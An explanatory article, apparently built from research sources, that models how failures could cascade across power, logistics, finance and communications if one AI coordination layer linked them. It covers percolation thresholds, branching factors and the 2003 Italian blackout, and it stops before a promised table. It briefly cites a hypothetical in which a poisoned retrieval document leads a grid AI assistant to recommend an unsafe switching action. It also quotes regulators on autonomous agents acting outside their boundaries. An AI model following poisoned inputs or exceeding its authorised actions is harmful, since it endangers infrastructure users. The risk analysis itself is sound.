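# What cascade models predict when one AI coordination layer links power, logistics, finance and communications

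## What a shared coordination layer is and what a cascade model measures

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which earlier failures cause later ones. For example, a power line trips, its current shifts to other lines, and one of these overheats and trips too, turning a local fault into a regional blackout. Cascade models use mathematics or simulation to describe such sequences within one network or across several. Researchers use them to study electricity grids, banking systems and transport.

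Most of these models are highly simplified, partly because data is scarce. D'Souza, Brummitt and Leicht (2014), in *Modeling Interdependent Networks as Random Graphs*, note that different owners run the infrastructures and have little incentive to share data, and that the couplings between infrastructures often become apparent only during extreme events. A simple model can still show which kinds of coupling would matter most if they existed.

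Artificial intelligence could add a new coupling between infrastructures. A shared coordination layer is an AI system, or several AI systems relying on the same model, software or signals, that issues decisions to more than one infrastructure. Such a layer might dispatch power stations, route freight, move money and steer data traffic using information from all four sectors. It could stop some failures early, but it could also let failures that used to stay within one sector spread to the others.

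### Four forms of the layer

In the simplest arrangement, one controller takes measurements from several sectors and sends commands to all of them, so the grid, the port and the payment system depend on a single machine. It can fail by no longer sending commands, which leaves each infrastructure to run under its local controls and the laws of physics (passive loss of control). It can also keep working but send commands that do damage (active misoperation).

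Separate controllers can also share a model. Suppose a grid operator and a freight company each run a copy of the same language model on their own computers, with no connection through which a failure could spread. Both copies still carry any flaw that training left in the model, so an input that exposes the flaw may cause the same mistake at both firms at the same time. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail from one cause without one failure triggering another. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, extend the idea to the whole AI supply chain, from training data and model weights to cloud providers and update channels. They argue that a compromise anywhere in that chain can create common-mode risk across otherwise unconnected organizations.

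A shared cloud service has a different weakness. The controllers on it may use different models and so need not make the same mistakes, but an outage stops them all at once. A second host protects against an outage, which using several models does not, but it doesn't help with a flaw in a shared model. This distinction may be becoming less useful in practice, however. According to *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, global technology companies increasingly offer both the models and the infrastructure that runs them, which exposes their customers to both weaknesses.

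Finally, agents with different models, owners and hosts may still act together because they respond to the same signal, such as a price, a weather forecast or a security alert, which is called herding. A storm warning could lead one agent to buy fuel, another to pull lorries off the road and a third to sell an insurer's shares within the same minute, and each response might be sensible on its own. Reliance on a common outside signal is older than AI. Alves, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) note in *6G Resilience* that mobile networks use satellite navigation systems to keep time, and that weaknesses in this dependence can affect several sectors.

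A map of cables, pipes and roads would show none of the last three arrangements, so a modeller has to add them deliberately. Thapa and colleagues likewise observe that shared software, common models and synchronized automation can create paths for failure that purely physical models of interdependence leave out.

### A reference case

The simplest case that contains all these effects has four infrastructures and one layer. In power, the nodes are generators and substations, and the links are transmission lines. Logistics links ports, depots and warehouses by road, rail and shipping routes. Finance links banks, exchanges and clearing houses through payments and debts. Communications links masts, telephone exchanges and data centres by cable and radio. The layer receives measurements from all four infrastructures and sends decisions back to them. Its computers need electricity and data connections,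 so it also depends on the power and communications networks it coordinates.

The baseline for comparison is the same four infrastructures without the layer, which are already coupled. Alves and colleagues, for example, describe mutual dependence between mobile networks and smart grids. The layer therefore changes existing coupling. The outcome of most interest is joint failure, meaning severe failure of several infrastructures in the same period.

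### Networks, links and thresholds

Cascade models use two kinds of link. A connectivity link joins nodes within one network and carries power, goods, money or data. More of these links usually means more ways around a break. The mean degree, k, is the average number of connectivity links per node. A dependency link joins nodes in different networks and spreads failure between them, because the dependent node stops working if its partner does. For example, a mobile mast without batteries goes dead when its substation fails, however many good data links it has. The coupling fraction, q, is the share of nodes in one network that have a dependency link to another. If 300 of 1,000 masts depend on a substation, q is 0.3.

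Suppose a storm hits a grid of 1,000 substations, leaving 600 of the survivors connected in one piece and the other survivors in fragments of two or three. The piece of 600 is the giant component, the connected part that holds a substantial share of all nodes. Percolation models count only the nodes in the giant component as working. They count an undamaged substation in a fragment of three as lost, on the reasoning that such a small fragment probably contains no generator.

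The collapse threshold, p_c, is the fraction of nodes that must survive the first damage for any giant component to remain. In a large random network, where chance decides which nodes connect, the number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution. A node reached by following a link then has on average k further links, where k is the average number of links per node. If a fraction p of nodes survive, each working node reached leads to an average of pk new ones. The connected piece keeps growing only if pk is above 1, so p_c = 1/k. With an average of four links per node, a quarter of the nodes must survive.

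The share S of the original nodes that lie in the giant component solves S = p(1 − e^(−kS)). For k = 4, losing half the nodes leaves about 40 percent of the network connected, and losing 70 percent leaves about 9 percent. At 75 percent, no large connected component remains. The decline is steep towards the end but continuous, so an operator who watched it would have some warning.

D'Souza and colleagues show that when two random networks, a and b, are joined by ordinary connectivity links, a giant component appears at (1 − k_aa)(1 − k_bb) = k_ab k_ba, where k_ab is the average number of links from a node in a to nodes in b. If each network has an internal mean degree of 0.5, neither has a giant component alone, but one forms across both when nodes also average 0.5 links to the other network. Treating the two networks as a single merged network can give the wrong threshold. In one of their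 examples the merged network needs more links to form a giant component than the two-network calculation requires, and in another, where one of the networks has a few very well connected hubs, it needs fewer.

D'Souza and colleagues also note that models using similar techniques give contrasting results, some showing that interdependence makes systems radically more fragile and others that it makes them resilient. Much of this difference probably comes from the type of link. Connectivity links between networks add supply routes, though they can also carry overloads. Dependency links add conditions that a node must meet to function. When dependency links are present, the relevant quantity is the mutual giant component, the set of nodes that lie in the giant component of each interdependent network. A mast with working data connections drops out of this set if its substation is cut off from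 the grid's giant component.

### The branching factor

The branching factor is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Take a value of 0.8. The first failure causes 0.8 others on average, these cause 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the next round brings 0.512, and so on. The whole cascade, with the first failure included, averages

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 failures.

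At 0.9 the average is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. At 1 the sum has no limit. Above 1, a cascade can grow until nothing is left to fail, although some still stop by chance.

Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 45 percent of cascades at a branching factor of 0.8 end with the first failure, while the standard deviation of the total number of failures is 10, twice the mean. A system can therefore have a long run of trivial incidents even when it is close to the critical branching factor of 1.

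In the reference case, suppose that a failure in any of the four networks causes on average 0.5 further failures in its own network and 0.1 in each of the other three. (These numbers are illustrative.) In isolation, each network's cascades would average 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 failures. With the coupling, the branching factor is 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8 and the average cascade is 5 failures: 2.5 in the network where it began and about 0.83 in each of the others. A layer that raised the cross-network figure from 0.1 to 0.15 would bring the branching factor to 0.95 and the average cascade to 20. But if the layer also improved control within each network and cut the 0.5 to 0.3, the branching factor would be 0.75 and the average cascade 4, smaller than before the layer was introduced. Whether the layer makes cascades larger or smaller depends on how much it changes the within-network and cross-network figures,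 which nobody can measure directly until such a layer exists.

A common-mode fault changes the number of first failures but not the branching factor. One fault that strikes a node in each of the four networks at once starts four cascades, which together average 20 failures at a branching factor of 0.8.

The formula assumes that each failure acts independently and that the branching factor stays constant. A grid under stress violates both assumptions because the remaining lines are more heavily loaded after the tenth line fails than after the first.

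### Three families of model, three counts of failure

In a simple example, a power station sends 90 megawatts to a town over three identical lines, each with a capacity of 40 megawatts. Each line is carrying 30 megawatts when one of them fails.

A percolation model tracks only whether nodes are connected. A node fails when it drops out of the giant component or when a node it depends on fails. The town still has two lines to the power station, so the model counts no lost nodes.

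In a load-redistribution model, every element has a load and a capacity, and an overloaded element sheds its load onto others. Suppose three power lines share a load of 90 megawatts equally, and each can carry 40. If one fails, the other two must carry 45 each, so they fail too, and the cascade's size is three lines. D'Souza and colleagues use the best-known model of this family, the sandpile of Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, in which elements hold grains of sand and an overfull element spills its grains onto its neighbours, which may then overflow. Most cascades in the sandpile are small and a few are enormous. Real blackouts show a similar pattern. The energy that North American blackouts left unserved over 18 years roughly follows a power law across four orders of magnitude, so very large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would imply.

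Models of physical flow with control use the laws of physics to calculate where the electricity goes, then add how the controllers respond. They measure loss as the service that customers did not receive. If a controller cuts the town's demand from 90 to 80 megawatts before the remaining lines trip, each line carries 40 megawatts and the loss is 10. If the command comes too late, the town loses all 90 megawatts.

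Depending on the measure, one broken line thus counts as no failure, three failures or an 11 percent cut in supply. Two studies that disagree about the danger of a shared layer may therefore be counting different things. The choice also limits what a model can represent. Percolation models need little data and often have exact solutions, but on random networks they assume that failure spreads from neighbour to neighbour. D'Souza and colleagues point out that in real blackouts the failure of one line can bring down another hundreds of miles away. They add that such models describe the average over all networks of a given type, whereas an operator is concerned with only one network. Physical-flow models avoid the first of these problems for electricity, but they need detailed engineering data. Money and freight obey no comparable physical laws, so the approach is harder to apply to the rest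 of the reference case.

### How far AI advises and how far it acts

An AI system that forecasts demand affects a cascade only through the people or programs that use the forecast. An AI system in closed-loop control measures, decides and acts without anyone approving each step. The four sectors currently use AI more for forecasting and advice than for closed-loop control, though there are important exceptions.

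*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes uses of AI in physical infrastructure. Nine security agencies from seven countries produced it, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The agencies sort AI uses by control level. Close to the machinery, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. Higher up, predictive models warn operators of faults, forecast maintenance needs and recommend actions. Large language models typically sit higher still, in business systems, where they may work on data exported from the control network. The list includes potential uses as well as established ones, so it is not a record of current deployments.

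The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and they list cascading failure from "tighter coupling of actions" among the risks.

As an example of forecasting in the power sector, CISA and its partners mention equipment vendors who build in models that predict how grid frequency will behave. Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical case that shows how little can separate advice from control. A transmission operator uses an AI assistant to sort incidents and support decisions. An attacker corrupts one of the documents the assistant draws on, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. Although the assistant's role is formally only advisory, a tired operator with little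 time accepts the recommendation.

Logistics is the least documented of the four sectors. The agencies' account of controllers, fault warnings and maintenance forecasts applies to port cranes and rail signals as much as to turbines, and Thapa and colleagues list transportation among the sectors where operators increasingly deploy frontier AI. These general statements don't show how often AI dispatches vehicles or goods without approval.

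Communications engineers advocate closed loops most openly. Alves and colleagues describe machine learning that predicts maintenance needs, allocates network resources and recovers from faults autonomously, and they recommend control loops with AI built in as a foundation of sixth-generation mobile networks. Because they are proposing a design for networks that do not yet exist, their paper is weak evidence about what runs today.

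Finance has the clearest examples of AI already taking action. The FSB's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among current uses, along with models at several banks that approve or decline credit applications. These uses mostly rely on older forms of machine learning. The FSB found little evidence of generative AI in fully autonomous trading, though firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders. One large bank has an agent that watches for new patterns of fraud and drafts rules to block them. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect.

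Regulators expect this boundary to move. In its final guidance of October 2026, the FSB told firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also listed "disruption to connected systems" among the possible results when highly autonomous agents act outside their intended boundaries, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

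No single AI layer spans power, logistics, finance and communications. Existing systems belong to particular firms and do particular jobs, and a layer with a single controller remains hypothetical. Shared models and cloud services are much closer to present practice, but their extent is poorly known even in finance, the sector with the most systematic monitoring. The FSB surveyed its member authorities in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organization. Few respondents collected any data on whether AI was making firms' market behaviour more alike.

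## How failure passes back and forth between two dependent networks

A power grid and the communications network that helps control it depend on each other, because substations receive commands over data links and the equipment at each end of those links needs electricity. A failed substation can therefore disable a communications node, and losing that node may disable a substation somewhere else. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) represents this loop with a percolation model. In the model, two interdependent networks tolerate much less damage than either would alone, and they collapse suddenly. A shared coordination layer would be part of such a loop with both power and communications.

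### The model, stage by stage

This example uses a power network A and a communications network B with the same number of nodes. The connectivity links within each network are random. A dependency link joins each node in A to exactly one node in B, and the two nodes depend on each other, so the coupling fraction is 1.

The initial damage removes a random fraction 1 − p of A's nodes, together with their partners in B. The cascade then runs as follows:

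1. Some of A's surviving nodes have lost their path to A's giant component. They fail, and so do their partners in B.
2. These losses break up B. The nodes outside B's giant component fail, and so do their partners in A.
3. A breaks up further, more of its nodes lose their path to the giant component, and the process repeats until a stage brings no new failures.

The nodes that remain after the cascade form the mutual giant component. Failure passes back and forth between networks A and B only if their links differ. If B had exactly the same links as A, any nodes cut off in A would also be cut off in B, and the cascade would end after the first stage.

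The final size follows from a short argument. Let P be the fraction of the original nodes in the mutual giant component, and let both networks have mean degree k. To belong to the component, a node must have survived the initial damage, which has probability p. It also needs at least one link to the component within its own network. The number of such links follows a Poisson distribution with mean kP, so the probability of having at least one is 1 − e^(−kP). Its partner must meet the same condition in the other network. Multiplying the three probabilities gives

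P = p[1 − e^(−kP)]².

The law for a single network is the same but without the square. The square raises the collapse threshold from p_c = 1/k to p_c = 2.4554/k, and P is still 1.2564/k at that threshold.

With four links per node, a single network collapses when 75 percent of its nodes are gone, but the pair collapses at about 39 percent. Just before the pair collapses, 31 percent of its nodes still work, compared with 54 percent in a single network with the same damage. Slightly more damage reduces the pair's share to zero.

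The recursion in Buldyrev and colleagues' model also gives the size of the giant component after each stage. For k = 4, the table compares initial damage of 38 percent, just below the threshold, with 40 percent, just above it.

| Stage | Nodes still working, 38% removed at the start | Nodes still working, 40% removed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 53% |
| 2 | 47% | 43% |
| 3 | 43% | 39% |
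| 4 | 41% | 36% |
| 8 | 38% | 30% |
| 12 | 37% | 22% |
| 14 | 37% | 11% |
| 15 | 37% | 0% |

For the first few stages the two cascades look alike. In the right-hand column, the loss per stage shrinks from 9 percentage points to about 1.4 around stage eight, then grows again. An operator could easily mistake the slowdown for recovery. The review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) shows the same plateau in simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each. The plateau gets longer closer to the threshold. In the 2009 preprint of their paper with the same title, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues derive that the number of stages just past the threshold grows as 1/√(p_c − p), so halving the distance to the threshold makes the cascade about 40 percent longer. But a stage has no fixed duration in the model, so the model can't be used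 to estimate how many minutes an operator would have.

The threshold is perfectly sharp only for infinitely large networks. In finite networks, some pairs survive and others collapse within a range of damage levels, depending on their random wiring. According to the preprint, this range narrows as 1/√N, where N is the number of nodes, so it is 10 times wider for a network of 1,000 nodes than for one of 100,000.

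### Why the collapse is abrupt

Suppose that 38 percent of the nodes are gone and only 5 percent of the original nodes still form a working component. With k = 4, a node has a link to that component within one network with probability 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 percent. In a single network, 62 percent of nodes survived the damage and 18 percent of those have such a link, so 11 percent of the original nodes are connected to the component. That is more than 5 percent, so a small working component can grow. In the pair, a node needs a link in both networks, so the share falls to 0.62 × 0.18², or 2 percent, and the component shrinks to nothing.

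A single network can shrink gradually to zero as damage increases, but two dependent networks collapse abruptly because a small mutual component cannot sustain itself, however close the damage is to the threshold. Once the cascade pushes the component below the minimum sustainable size, the remaining nodes fail too.

Hubs can become a weakness when each node needs a working partner in the other network. Some networks have a broad degree distribution, meaning that most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. Such a network withstands random damage well on its own, because the hubs hold it together and are rarely removed by chance. For the broadest distributions, the share of nodes that must survive to keep a single network connected falls towards zero as the network grows. In a dependent pair, a hub with 50 power lines may rely on a communications node with one data link, and it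 fails when that link does. A broad distribution also has more nodes with few links than a narrower one with the same average, and these nodes are easy to cut off. In simulations with 50,000 nodes per network and a mean degree of 4, Buldyrev and colleagues found that pairs with broader distributions tolerated less damage.

This finding depends on hubs being paired by chance with poorly connected partners. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) cite other work showing that coupled networks are generally robust to random failure when hubs depend on hubs. They add that a grid's control network often has a layout close to the grid's own, since both developed in the same places. That would also weaken the back-and-forth, which requires the two networks to break in different places.

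Havlin and colleagues calculate that both the threshold and the jump shrink as one network becomes denser than the other. In the limit, the dense network never fragments, and the pair behaves like the sparse network alone.

### When only some nodes depend on the other network

The model's least realistic assumption is that every node needs a partner. A communications node may have a generator, and a substation can often run for a while without commands. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let a fraction q_A of power nodes depend on communications and a fraction q_B of communications nodes depend on power.

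Suppose that every communications node needs power, so q_B = 1, and that both networks have a mean degree of 4. Solving Parshani and colleagues' equations for different values of q_A gives these results:

| Power nodes that need communications (q_A) | Power nodes removed when communications lose their giant component | Communications nodes working at that point | Power nodes working at that point |
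|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Gradual decline to 0% | 25% |
| 0.208 | 54% | Gradual decline to 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 46% | Drop from 17% to 0% | Drop from 26% to about 4% |
| 1 | 39% | Drop from 31% to 0% | Drop from 31% to 0% |

Collapse changes from gradual to abrupt at q_A = 0.208. Below that value, failures still pass between the networks in stages and communications still fail before power does, but communications decline continuously, with no jump at the end. In the model, a network whose nodes have local controls and backup power can therefore depend considerably on another without collapsing suddenly.

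This reassurance depends on the shape of the networks. For networks with broad degree distributions, *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012) found that the giant component drops sharply and then declines smoothly to zero. Geography can remove the safe range. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models two square lattices, in which nodes connect only to their neighbours, roughly as in a road or power network. A single lattice needs 59.3 percent of its nodes to survive, and a fully coupled pair needs 82.6 percent. These lattices collapse abruptly at any coupling fraction above zero, so they have no equivalent of the 0.208 threshold for random networks.

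The fully coupled model is also hard to reconcile with how sparse real grids are. Korkali and colleagues use a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, so each node has 2.42 links on average. Two random networks that depend on each other completely need an average of at least 2.4554 links at each node to have a mutual giant component, so at the Polish grid's density they would have none even before anything failed. The Polish grid is not a random network, but the comparison suggests that full one-to-one coupling is a poor literal description of a working grid.

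For a coordination layer, q_A is the share of power nodes that stop when the layer stops. It could be near zero even if the layer sends instructions to every substation, provided each substation can run safely under local control. If operators came to rely on the layer and removed those local controls, q_A would rise without any change to the map of the network.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

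Buldyrev and colleagues introduce their model with the blackout of 28 September 2003, which cut power to all of Italy except Sardinia. In their account, which cites *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato and colleagues, 2008), the shutdown of power stations brought down parts of the communications network, which in turn shut down more power stations. Their map of a cascade spreading through both networks from one failed power station comes from running the model on Italian network data, with each server assigned to the nearest power station. It does not reconstruct the actual blackout, and Havlin and colleagues themselves label it a "cartoon" of a typical cascade. The account has nevertheless become a standard example. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013), for instance, repeats that substations failed because they had lost their control.

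The official inquiry describes a different chain of events. According to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), published by UCTE, the association of European grid operators, a Swiss transmission line tripped at 03:01 after electricity arced from it to a tree. Its load shifted to other lines and overloaded a second Swiss line, which could carry the extra current for about 15 minutes. At 03:11 the Swiss control centre telephoned its Italian counterpart and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts. The cut took effect at 03:21 but was too small, and the second line tripped at 03:25. Within about 12 seconds the remaining lines to Italy disconnected automatically.

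Italy had been importing about a quarter of its electricity. Once its grid was isolated, the frequency fell and power stations shut down automatically. Customers were also disconnected automatically, but this could not restore the balance between supply and demand. The grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation.

UCTE gives four main reasons for the blackout: the failure to reconnect the first line, the slow and inadequate response to the overload on the second, instability and voltage collapse in Italy, and the maintenance of trees near the lines. It does not list a breakdown of the communications network. As an association of grid operators, UCTE has an interest in the inquiry's outcome, but the Italian and French regulators, who blamed the Swiss operators much more directly, also attributed the loss of the second line to mistakes in handling the overload.

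Communications failed later in the blackout. A report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre quotes the Italian regulator's finding that the systems for operating the grid remotely had no power from 08:00 to 14:40 because their emergency supplies were inadequate. Engineers had to use satellite links and switch equipment by hand, which slowed the restoration. Failed attempts to restart power stations without power from the grid also caused much of the delay. Power returned to nearly all of the north before 08:00, to the centre around midday and to Sicily at 21:40. According to Johnson's account of the blackout, the mobile phone network also began to fail as its transceivers lost power and other parts of it became overloaded.

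The timing is hard to reconcile with the percolation story. The collapse took minutes, and the documented loss of remote control came more than four hours later. Korkali and colleagues draw the distinction that matters here: communication failures reportedly made the blackout longer, which is different from making it cover a wider area. Their explanation for the weak return path is that grid operators mostly use their own control networks, separate from the public internet, and almost always give the nodes batteries. When a control node does fail, its substation generally keeps running under local controls and the physics of the grid. (In most of their own simulations, more coupling between power and communications reduces vulnerability.)

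In Italy, failure passed both ways between the networks only after the grid had collapsed. Loss of power disabled communications once the emergency supplies ran out, and loss of communications then delayed the return of power. *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* (2020) argues that this pattern is better documented than failures that jump between networks and immediately disable nodes. Direct evidence of such jumps is limited, whereas at least 85 incidents after Hurricane Sandy involved one network's repair depending on another. The percolation model doesn't include repair, so it misses this form of dependence. A coordination layer could make this dependence worse if operators needed the layer to restart the grid while the layer's own computers were waiting for power.

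### A laboratory version

The most direct experimental test uses superconducting films, because researchers can't switch off a country's substations at random to look for a threshold. In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) built two thin films of amorphous indium oxide, which loses its electrical resistance at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. The films are disordered, so different spots become superconducting at different temperatures. Current flows without resistance as long as superconducting spots form a connected path across the film, which corresponds to a giant component.

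The team separated the films with a layer of aluminium oxide that blocks electricity but conducts heat. Heat acts as the dependency link:

1. A spot in one film stops superconducting and starts to give off heat.
2. The heat warms the spot directly above or below it in the other film, which may then fail too.
3. Current in the second film shifts away from the failed spot and can overload others.
4. These heat the first film, and the process repeats.

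When the researchers warmed and then cooled each film alone, its resistance rose and fell gradually along the same curve. When both films carried similar currents of about 15 microamperes or more, their resistances jumped together. The films then recovered only after cooling well below the temperature at which they had failed, an effect called hysteresis. Lower currents generate less heat, which left the coupling too weak to lock the films together.

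The experiment shows that two networks with gradual transitions can collapse abruptly once they depend on each other, in a physical system as well as in theory. It comes from the same research circle as the theory, and Shlomo Havlin co-authored both. A larger limitation is that the researchers built the dependence into the experiment. The Italian case leaves in doubt whether substations and control nodes depend on each other in this way, and the films have no batteries, local controllers or staff. The films do share one feature with infrastructure that the percolation model lacks, since current that leaves a failed spot adds to the load on others.

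In *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026) used a simulation calibrated to the experiment to study how the distance heat travels affects the collapse. In earlier percolation models of spatial networks, the collapse is gradual when dependency links are very short. At intermediate lengths, a damaged patch forms and spreads outwards, and at long range the whole network fails at once. The simulated superconductor, a square lattice of 100 by 100 segments, has the same three regimes. Its critical temperature on cooling, which corresponds to the collapse threshold, also peaks at an intermediate range, as the earlier models would suggest.

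When researchers heated a two-layer superconductor, long-range coupling could stabilize it, the opposite of its usual effect in percolation models. The same amount of heat spread over a larger area warms each spot less, so a longer dependency is weaker. In the percolation model, a dependency link has the same strength at any length.

The right assumption for infrastructure depends on what passes along the link. A regional shortage of fuel or spare generating capacity can spread thinly over many sites, much as heat does. Control signals are more like the links in the percolation model, because a substation that cannot run without commands stops completely when it loses them, whether the data centre is next door or 1,000 kilometres away. If a coordination layer replaced nearby controllers with a few remote data centres, it would lengthen the dependency links without weakening them, unless local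 backups could take over.

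## One control network on which every infrastructure depends

A simple model puts the coordination layer at the centre of a star. In the reference case, the hub is the layer's own network of control sites, joined by data links. Dependency links run from the hub to power, logistics, finance and communications. *Robustness of a Network of Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) extended the two-network model to any number of networks, so its result covers this star.

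### The law for n networks

The model has n random networks with the same number of nodes and the same mean degree k. Each node has one partner in every network linked to its own, and partners fail together. The initial damage hits only one network and leaves a fraction p of its nodes intact.

The argument for a dependent pair extends directly. A node and its n − 1 direct and indirect partners must now each have a link to the working component of their own network, so P, the share of nodes that still work at the end, satisfies

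P = p[1 − e^(−kP)]ⁿ.

To find the collapse threshold, write y for kP and rearrange:

kp = y/(1 − e^(−y))ⁿ.

For two or more networks, the right-hand side has a minimum where e^y = 1 + ny. If kp is below that minimum, the only solution is P = 0, and everything fails. For n = 5, the minimum is kp = 3.82, at y = 2.66. The table gives the results for other values of n and shows what they imply for networks with four links per node.

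| Number of networks (n) | k × p_c | Nodes lost at collapse, k = 4 | Nodes working just before, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | Gradual decline to 0% |
| 2 | 2.46 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 3.09 | 23% | 48% |
| 4 | 3.51 | 12% | 58% |
| 5 | 3.82 | 4.4% | 67% |

The last row shows the reference case with its hub. Losing 4.4 percent of the nodes in any one of the five networks destroys all five, although 67 percent of nodes still work just before that point. Four fully interdependent infrastructures without a layer would survive losses of up to 12 percent, so in this model the layer removes almost two thirds of their tolerance.

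The system is even weaker if the damage is spread evenly across the networks. Each set of five partners then has five chances to lose a member, so p⁵ replaces p, and a loss of 0.9 percent in every network is enough to cause collapse.

These figures depend strongly on the average number of links per node. With five links instead of four, the five networks tolerate a loss of 24 percent, and with six links 36 percent. With fewer than 3.82 links, they have no mutual giant component even when undamaged. At four links, 17 percent of nodes are outside the mutual giant component before any damage, because a random network contains some nodes with few links or none, and each of these disables its partners.

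How links are distributed among nodes matters as much as their average number. A companion paper, *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* (2011), compares random networks with networks in which every node has the same number of links. The uniform networks are far more robust because they have no nodes with only one link. For five uniform networks with exactly four links at each node, the equations give a tolerance of 29 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for random networks with the same average. Engineers choose where the links go in real infrastructures, so the 4.4 percent figure is a poor estimate for any real set of them.

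### Why a star is no worse than a chain

The law depends on the number of networks but not on how they are arranged. Suppose a substation, a depot, a bank branch, a mast and a control site are partners. In a star, each of the other four has a dependency link to the control site. In a chain, the substation links to the depot, the depot to the bank branch, and so on. Either way, if one of the five fails, they all fail. The same sets of five survive in both arrangements, so the mutual giant component is the same.

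The arrangement of the networks affects how the cascade unfolds. Damage that starts in the hub of a star reaches every other network in one step, while damage that starts at one end of a five-network line takes four steps to reach the other end. In the companion paper's simulations, lines, stars and trees went through different intermediate stages but finished with the same share of working nodes.

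In this result, a central controller seems no more dangerous than a string of pairwise dependencies because every node is assumed to depend completely on its partners. Under that assumption, a failed bank branch does exactly as much damage as a failed control site, so the hub has no special role. Modellers have to relax the assumption to learn anything about central control.

### When the centre matters

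The published version of *Robustness of a Network of Networks* (Gao et al., 2011) reports that the arrangement does matter in a star whose networks depend on one another only partially. *Robustness of network of networks under targeted attack* (Dong, Gao et al., 2013) gives equations for such a star in which the strength of dependency can differ by direction.

For example, suppose that each infrastructure shares mutual dependency links with the hub at 20 percent of its nodes, and that random damage removes the same share of nodes from all five networks. An infrastructure node then has a 20 percent chance of depending on a control site, while a control site has a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, chance of depending on a node in at least one of the four infrastructures. With k = 4, the hub loses its giant component when the damage removes 53 percent of nodes, while the infrastructures keep theirs until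 69 percent. If the hub served only one infrastructure, it would also last until 69 percent. Dong and colleagues likewise find that the central network becomes more vulnerable as more networks are attached to it, in their case under attacks that target nodes by their number of links.

Bianconi and Dorogovtsev (2014), in *Multiple percolation transitions in a configuration model of network of networks*, found the same tendency in a much larger system. Their networks differ in how many dependencies each node has, and those with the most fail first. In one example, every network has a mean degree of 20, so it could lose 95 percent of its nodes before collapsing if it had no dependencies. With equal damage to every network, those with three dependencies per node collapse when about 7 percent of nodes are lost, those with two at 19 percent, and those with one at 36 percent.

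In a single network, by contrast, the best-connected nodes are usually the last to be cut off, because a node stays connected as long as one of its neighbours is connected. But a node fails if it loses any of the partners it depends on.

Bianconi and Dorogovtsev assume infinitely many networks and let the nodes of one network depend on different sets of other networks. They call the case of a finite number a challenging problem, and four infrastructures with one hub make only five networks, so their percentages don't apply to a coordination layer. Heavily dependent networks still fail first for the same reason, as the five-network example above shows.

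### Which way the dependency runs

A substation may need instructions from the layer without the layer needing that substation. Suppose that every infrastructure node depends on a control site, no control site depends on an infrastructure, and the hub loses 30 percent of its nodes. With k = 4 in every network, the cascade is short:

1. The damage cuts off some of the hub's surviving nodes, leaving 65 percent of the original hub in its giant component.
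2. The other 35 percent of control sites stop, and so do their partners in each infrastructure.
3. Each infrastructure breaks up a little further, which leaves about 59 percent of its nodes working.

The cascade stops there because failures do not spread back to the hub. If the dependencies run both ways across all five networks, the same 30 percent loss far exceeds the 4.4 percent limit, and nothing survives.

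In the one-way case, the damage to each infrastructure does not depend on how many infrastructures the hub serves. A hub that served 40 would leave each with the same 59 percent of its nodes. As in the earlier one-way pair of power and communications networks, the infrastructures decline gradually and lose their giant components only when about 60 percent of the hub's nodes are gone. One-way dependency still produces joint failure, since all four infrastructures lose around 40 percent of their nodes to the same event.

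Local controls limit this damage. If the whole hub fails but only 20 percent of the nodes in each infrastructure cannot run without it, about 76 percent of each infrastructure keeps working. If half the nodes cannot run without it, 40 percent of each infrastructure keeps working, and if three quarters cannot, no giant component remains.

### The layer's own electricity and data

A real coordination layer would also depend on the infrastructures it controls, because its computers need electricity and data connections. Korkali and colleagues include this dependence in their models of a power grid with a central control centre. Commands reach a substation only if a working communications path connects it to the centre, and communications nodes may fail when the grid does, depending on their backup power. In a variant they call the "Ideal Smart Grid", communications nodes keep working whatever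 happens to the grid.

The table below uses Dong and colleagues' equations to show how much the hub's own needs matter. Every infrastructure node needs its control site, the initial damage hits only the hub, and k = 4. The share of control sites that need a working partner in an infrastructure varies. The middle column applies this share to each of the four infrastructures, while the right-hand column assumes that the hub needs only power and communications, as in the reference case.

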